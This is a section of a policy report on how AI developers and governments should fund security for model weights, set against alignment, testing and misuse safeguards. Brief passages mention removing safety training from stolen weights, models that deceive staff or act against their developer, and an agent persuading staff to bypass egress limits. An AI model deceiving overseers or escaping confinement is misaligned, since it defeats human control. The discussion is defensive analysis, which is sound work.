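A developer may also prepare a secure site and never use it. Nevo says one advantage of these tools is that having them does not itself slow AI progress. Using them would slow it, so a company in a close race might keep postponing the move. The developer should decide in advance which test result would make it move a model into the secure site, and let outsiders check that it does.

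### Closing the gap between private and public losses

The company in the earlier example would choose to spend $216 million on security, although $900 million would be best for everyone. Governments can use liability, insurance, subsidies or regulation to get companies to spend more, but each has different weaknesses.

If a developer were liable for all the harm that followed a theft, its expected loss would be $10 billion and it would choose to spend $900 million on security without being told to. CNAS recommends that legislators decide in advance who is liable instead of leaving the question to the courts. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth. If it would go bankrupt after paying 40% of the damage, it would spend only about $532 million. Victims may also never learn that the attacker used a stolen model. Mengesha suggests bonds that companies would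 forfeit if they failed to take promised actions in an emergency, so that at least some of the money would be available.

Insurance could improve a developer's security as well as spread its losses, because an insurer can inspect the site and charge less if it is secure. CNAS wants governments to support a market for it. But without liability, the developer would insure only its own losses, so insurance wouldn't address the harm to others. Insurers also have no record of weight thefts to base premiums on, and they often refuse to cover wars and some attacks by states. Insurance is therefore most promising for fires, sabotage by criminals and power failures.

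Subsidies would let the public pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. To persuade the company in the example to spend $900 million, the government would have to pay 90 cents of every dollar, or $810 million. Part of this would replace money the company would have spent anyway. Subsidies make more sense for things that no single company would develop for everyone, such as tamper-resistant chips or a pilot SL5 site. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs to pay for safety research. A similar tax could pay for security, so AI companies would bear the cost rather than taxpayers.

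Regulation is the best way to deal with competitive pressure to underspend on security, since a company loses less by spending if its rivals have to do the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that American developers first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the requirements become stricter as models become more capable. Auditors could later examine usage reports from the largest data centres. CNAS doubts that rigid rules can keep up with AI and prefers to change companies' incentives, for example by attaching security conditions to approvals for new data centres or using the government's power as a customer.

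A rule also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. The company in the example would save $468 million by ignoring a requirement to spend $900 million, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter it. The largest European fine in the earlier example was $600 million, but if regulators caught only half of all violators, the average penalty would be $300 million, which is still less than the company would save.

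Governments could sensibly require the cheap safeguards by law, with outside inspections, and spend public money on protection against foreign states. Companies can reasonably pay for their own guards, vetting and locks. Public money makes more sense for SL5 because much of its benefit is to national security and companies would need the government's help to reach it anyway. Liability would be a useful addition for harms that victims can trace to a particular theft, but relying on it for a catastrophe would be risky because the developer might have no money left to pay.

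## Physical security against other safety investments

Money that a developer spends on physical security can't also be spent on making its models behave well. Jones estimates a sensible safety budget but not how to divide it. To decide, a developer has to compare which harms each investment reduces, how soon it helps, and how well it still works when another protection fails.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Model testing measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Misuse safeguards, such as refusals, filters and checks on customers, stop people from using a model to cause harm. Preparation for failure, such as backups, emergency plans or vaccine stockpiles, limits the damage when something goes wrong.

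| Investment | Harm it mainly reduces | How soon it helps | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Break-ins, tampering, sabotage, theft by people on site | Weeks for guards, years for a new building | Secure networks and honest staff |
| Cybersecurity | Theft and tampering over a network | Days for a software fix, years for new chips | Machines that nobody has tampered with |
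| Alignment research | Harm from a model with the wrong goals | Unknown | Tests that show whether it worked, and a developer who applies it |
| Model testing | None by itself | Weeks | Managers who act on the results |
| Misuse safeguards | Harm by customers and others who use the service | On the day of release | The developer keeping control of the weights |
| Preparation for failure | Damage that the other investments didn't prevent | Months to years | Somebody noticing the failure in time |

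Physical security and cybersecurity depend on each other, so a developer should spend the next dollar on whichever is weaker. The developer should also fund model testing early to learn which models need expensive protection. Without testing, the developer has to guard every model as if it were dangerous or risk leaving a dangerous one exposed.

### What a thief can remove

Misuse safeguards depend on the security of the weights more than any other investment in the table does, because someone who steals the weights can bypass or remove the safeguards. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish says his research group, Palisade, removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Meta had published that model's weights, but someone who stole a more capable model could try the same thing.

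Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, argues that model theft would also undermine alignment work. Many plans for handling a powerful model assume a careful developer. OpenAI, for example, planned to have AI systems with roughly human abilities do alignment research. A thief could use the same systems to build more capable AI instead. Ladish expects a government or group that steals a model to be under pressure and therefore less careful than the original developer. This seems likely, but an intelligence agency might be quite cautious with a system it didn't build and doesn't fully understand.

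Guarding a model's weights does not improve the model's behavior. If the model helps a customer design a weapon, or deceives the staff who use it, it will do so just as readily when its weights are well protected.

Security becomes a higher priority as misuse safeguards improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public AI service without misuse safeguards has a 10% chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe. There is also a 5% chance that someone steals the weights, and a 20% chance that a stolen copy leads to a catastrophe. Theft then adds one percentage point to the risk, so the developer should add misuse safeguards first. If those safeguards cut the service's risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 1.5%, and theft accounts for two-thirds of it. Neither investment does much about any risk that the model causes a catastrophe by itself.

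### What the expert surveys can tell a developer

Researchers have asked experts several times which safety measures matter most, but in early surveys the experts approved of nearly everything, so their answers don't show what to fund first. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts to respond to 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 took part. On average, 85.2% of them agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and audits by outsiders. Respondents were less certain about security, with 13.7% answering "I don't know" about security standards and 12.8% neutral about tracking copies of the weights.

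For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 people, and 76 of them rated how well each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. The experts also picked the ten measures that would work best together. They had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised it.

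Risk management measures did better than protection of unreleased weights. "Advanced information security", meaning cybersecurity and insider safeguards for those weights, drew mixed responses and did not make the list of eight priorities. The list included incident reporting (70–91% agreement, depending on the type of risk), outside audits before release (62–87%), and governance structures such as risk officers, internal auditors and approval by several people (59–79%).

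The experts' comments suggest that few of them thought security was useless. One called it a "no-brainer", and another thought it was a bare minimum that would do little to advance AI safety. Security also ranked lower because the survey covered harms that it does little to prevent. Protecting a model's weights doesn't make the model less discriminatory, and Uuk and colleagues report that one expert thought existing public models were already good enough for spreading misinformation. Security would probably have ranked higher in a survey about weapons alone. Only 7.9% of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey is also weak evidence of what security staff at AI companies think.

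*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the think tank IAPS, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded. They rated the importance and tractability of the areas they knew about on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

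| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Security of weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 |
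| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |

The experts thought security engineering was about as important as testing but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Their doubt is sensible and matters more to a charity than to a frontier developer. By the earlier estimate, $10 million would not pay for two years of guards at ten posts. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suggest larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for infrastructure security.

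Between three and nine people rated each area in the table, so small differences between the scores are not meaningful. The survey also included data centre security as a research area, but it did not rank among the 15 most promising. Its seven raters disagreed more than the raters of almost any other area, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for both importance and tractability.

Gekker and colleagues compared security projects with each other. At their workshop, 14 experts scored 68 projects for importance, and seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. The researchers stretched the importance scores so that a 5 counted as 100 and a 4 as 10, which means that one enthusiastic vote could outweigh several lukewarm ones. They then calculated:

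Cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| A secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Government help with background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| A public library of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

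The library scores over 100 times higher than confidential computing on cost-effectiveness, although the experts thought it far less important. It scores well because it takes little effort and because the formula lowers the scores of projects that other people are already working on. That adjustment is reasonable for a funder looking for a neglected project, but it makes no sense for a developer deciding whether to protect its own building, which other companies' security doesn't protect. Background checks look more cost-effective than secure chips, which fits the rough costs in the previous section. None of the 20 leading projects consists of guards or buildings.

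None of these surveys directly ranks spending on physical security against other safety spending, and the MIT-led Delphi study described earlier asked about dangers, not safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues come closest, but they asked about research, and measures such as hiring guards don't require any. The surveys are good evidence that specialists want outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, but they offer little evidence that a developer can do without physical security.

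### Whether security is unusually solvable

The main argument for giving security priority is that spending reliably improves it. Ladish calls it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because engineers already know how to secure most of the individual parts and don't need a scientific breakthrough. Nobody can say the same about alignment. He also points to rapid growth in the field. Anthropic's security team grew from two people working part-time in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024.

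His own examples make the problem look harder. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, yet Chinese spies obtained many of the plans by first breaking into less secure contractors. A frontier developer also has many suppliers. Even if it knows how to secure each part, it may still fail to secure all of them at once, and an attacker needs to find only one weak supplier.

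Ladish also expects full protection against the most capable states to be slow and expensive. He cites RAND's view that the research could take five years, and guesses, by his own account without good calibration, that the work would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Much of his apparent disagreement with the experts in the IAPS survey comes from the difference in budgets. They doubted that $10 million could achieve much, while Ladish was thinking of budgets hundreds of times larger. His argument is strongest for the levels below SL5, where known methods can achieve a lot and cost much less.

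Secure buildings have long lead times, which is another reason to give them priority over things a company can add quickly, such as extra testers. Alignment research may take even longer, so this isn't a reason to rank it below secure buildings.

Theft is also irreversible, whereas a developer can often correct a faulty filter the same day. This is a good reason to spend more on protecting weights than on stopping minor misuse. It is a weaker reason to prioritize security over alignment research or tests for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control could be just as hard to reverse.

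### Leaked ideas and copied models

Critics of spending on weight security can object that a competitor doesn't need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which technical know-how could leak, in nine categories. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. At their two highest levels, this could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Few companies would accept these measures for every useful idea, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which ideas warrant them.

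The strength of this objection depends on who the thief is. A terrorist group that learned a training technique would still need thousands of accelerators to use it, so guarding the weights keeps the model out of its hands. A wealthy state may already have the accelerators, so the technique could be worth nearly as much to it as the weights, although training would still take months and a great deal of money. The objection is therefore strongest against SL5, the most expensive protection, which is meant for those states. It hardly affects the case for cheaper measures, some of which, such as vetting and limits on visitors, protect ideas as well as weights.

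Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers (distillation). A developer that secures its weights but lets anonymous customers collect millions of answers has left an easier route open, so it should check for suspicious accounts before it pays for tamper-resistant chips. Distillation is much less of a threat to a model that only the company's own staff can use, so the case for guarding that model's weights is stronger.

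The most serious objection of this kind is that a thief could soon download a similar model for free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap is longer for unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, someone who steals it at the start gets it ten months before an open equivalent appears. The four-month estimate is also an average across many abilities, and open models may take longer to match a particular dangerous ability.

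A short lag also weakens the case for misuse safeguards, since a customer refused by one company can wait and download a similar model, but it strengthens the case for preparation. Four months could be long enough to fix the software weaknesses that a new model can find, but only if work starts immediately. It is not long enough to develop and distribute most vaccines. A developer that gains time through good security should therefore also fund preparation, for example by giving software companies early access to the model so that they can fix their products.

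### Secrecy, power and escaping agents

Stronger security can make a company harder to supervise. Outside researchers can't easily study a model on an isolated network, and staff who work under strict confidentiality may hesitate to report a problem. This drawback matters because the experts in these surveys wanted outside scrutiny most. Two-thirds to three-quarters of the respondents in Uuk and colleagues' survey also thought whistleblower protection would be effective.

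Security also protects whoever controls the model. If a company or government has a system far more capable than anyone else's, physical security keeps out foreign spies and terrorists, but it also helps the owner keep that advantage for itself and does not prevent the owner from misusing the model. Ladish favours a partnership between government and industry to reach the highest level of security. This could bring more oversight, but it could also give control of the model to a state with its own ambitions.

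The best way to combine strong security with outside scrutiny is to let inspectors in. A regulator or an independent auditor could work inside the secured zone, after the same vetting as the staff, and report its conclusions without publishing the details. Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues suggested inspections at companies' sites and regulators based there permanently. Developers could also require an outsider's approval before anyone removes a powerful model's restrictions. These measures would not be a complete solution, since inspectors can become too friendly with the company they inspect.

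A different objection is that guards and walls protect against the wrong attacker. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026 did so through networks, so stronger fences would not have stopped them. Gekker and colleagues point out that an AI agent can't plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps it. Human attackers are also using AI to work faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how AI companies protect their own models, the time between discovering a software weakness and confirming a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours.

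This is a good reason for a developer with weak networks to fix them before buying a better fence. But some defences against an AI agent are physical, such as hardware egress limits and isolated networks. Both fail if somebody on the site plugs in an unauthorised cable, perhaps because the agent persuaded them to. Controls on staff and equipment therefore remain useful against AI agents, though perimeter fences and vehicle barriers do almost nothing to stop them.

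### Protecting the riskiest internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which a company would apply stricter rules to any internal model that poses more risk than its best public one. Those rules would have to protect the model at least against routine operations by leading state agencies, which corresponds to SL4 on RAND's scale. The essay puts today's leading developers at roughly SL3.

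The riskiest models are often ones the public never sees. They include:

- versions without safety training, which staff use in tests and research
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive or cheat, so that they can study the behaviour
- versions with extra skill in fields such as hacking
- models that help with AI research and have access to the company's training systems.

The company would first inventory these models, then use an automated check to pick out the ones that need full testing and a risk assessment. The assessment would cover what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and what would happen if the model itself acted against the company. This would close a gap in OpenAI's policy, which gives extra protection to internal models that have reached the "Critical" level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. A small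 research version that nobody tests may never trigger that rule.

Running accelerators 10% slower would cost a $40 billion site about $4 billion, as estimated in the previous section. If the riskiest models ran on only 5% of the machines, and only those machines were slowed, the cost would fall to about $200 million. The company could also try the strictest doors, searches and escorts in one hall first, to learn how much they disrupt work before extending them.

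Safety researchers use many of these models, so the proposal's strictest rules would slow alignment research and testing in particular. The essay recommends asking staff what they need and designing the controls around it, which would reduce the delay but not remove it.

The other weakness is that a risky version may differ little from the public one. If a thief can take the ordinary weights from a less secure hall and remove the safety training for a few hundred dollars, locking up the version without that training achieves little. Differential security is therefore most useful when the internal model is much more capable than anything the company has released, or when its special skills would be expensive to reproduce. For other versions, the developer has to protect the ordinary weights as well as the risky ones.

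### How the ranking changes with the main danger

A developer's priorities should depend on the size of each danger and on how much of it a given sum would remove. Suppose the total expected harm from a model is $10 billion a year, and $100 million would pay for any one of three things: security that halves the harm from theft, safeguards that halve the harm from misuse, or research that removes a tenth of the harm from misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong goals). The table shows how much harm each would prevent under different beliefs about how the total is split among theft, misuse and misalignment. All the figures are invented.

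| Share of harm from theft, misuse and misalignment | Security | Misuse safeguards | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.7 billion |

In the last row, misalignment causes most of the harm, but misuse safeguards are still the best investment. Alignment research would rank above them if it removed more than about 14% of the harm from misalignment. Nobody has measured how much harm these investments remove, so well-informed people who agree about the dangers can still rank the investments differently.

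If theft is the main danger, security should be the first priority. The developer should begin with vetting, the two-person rule, network defences and egress limits, then move its most capable unreleased models into a secured zone. Walls are a high priority for a site still being planned, and a lower priority for a building that will hold only models whose equivalents anyone can download. Testing should be the next priority after security, because it shows which weights are worth stealing.

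If the main danger is misuse by customers, the developer should put its money into tests for dangerous abilities, filters and account checks. Physical security can stay basic until those work well. It then has to improve, because people who can no longer get dangerous help from the service have more reason to steal the model.

Alignment research, testing and close monitoring of the model's actions deserve most of the money if the main danger is misalignment. The useful physical measures in that case confine the model, such as isolated networks, hardware limits on outgoing data and a way for staff to cut the power or the connection by hand. These measures can give staff time to find out what has gone wrong, but they don't correct the model's goals, and they help much less once the company has given the model access to the outside world.

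Physical security and preparation for failure are clearly the top priorities against sabotage. Barriers around transformers, separate control networks, spare parts and capacity at another site all help to keep a service running, while alignment research and customer checks don't help when a data hall burns down. But most of the loss from a closed data centre falls on its owner and customers, unless hospitals or other essential services depend on it. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to pay for this protection, and public money would usually do more good elsewhere.
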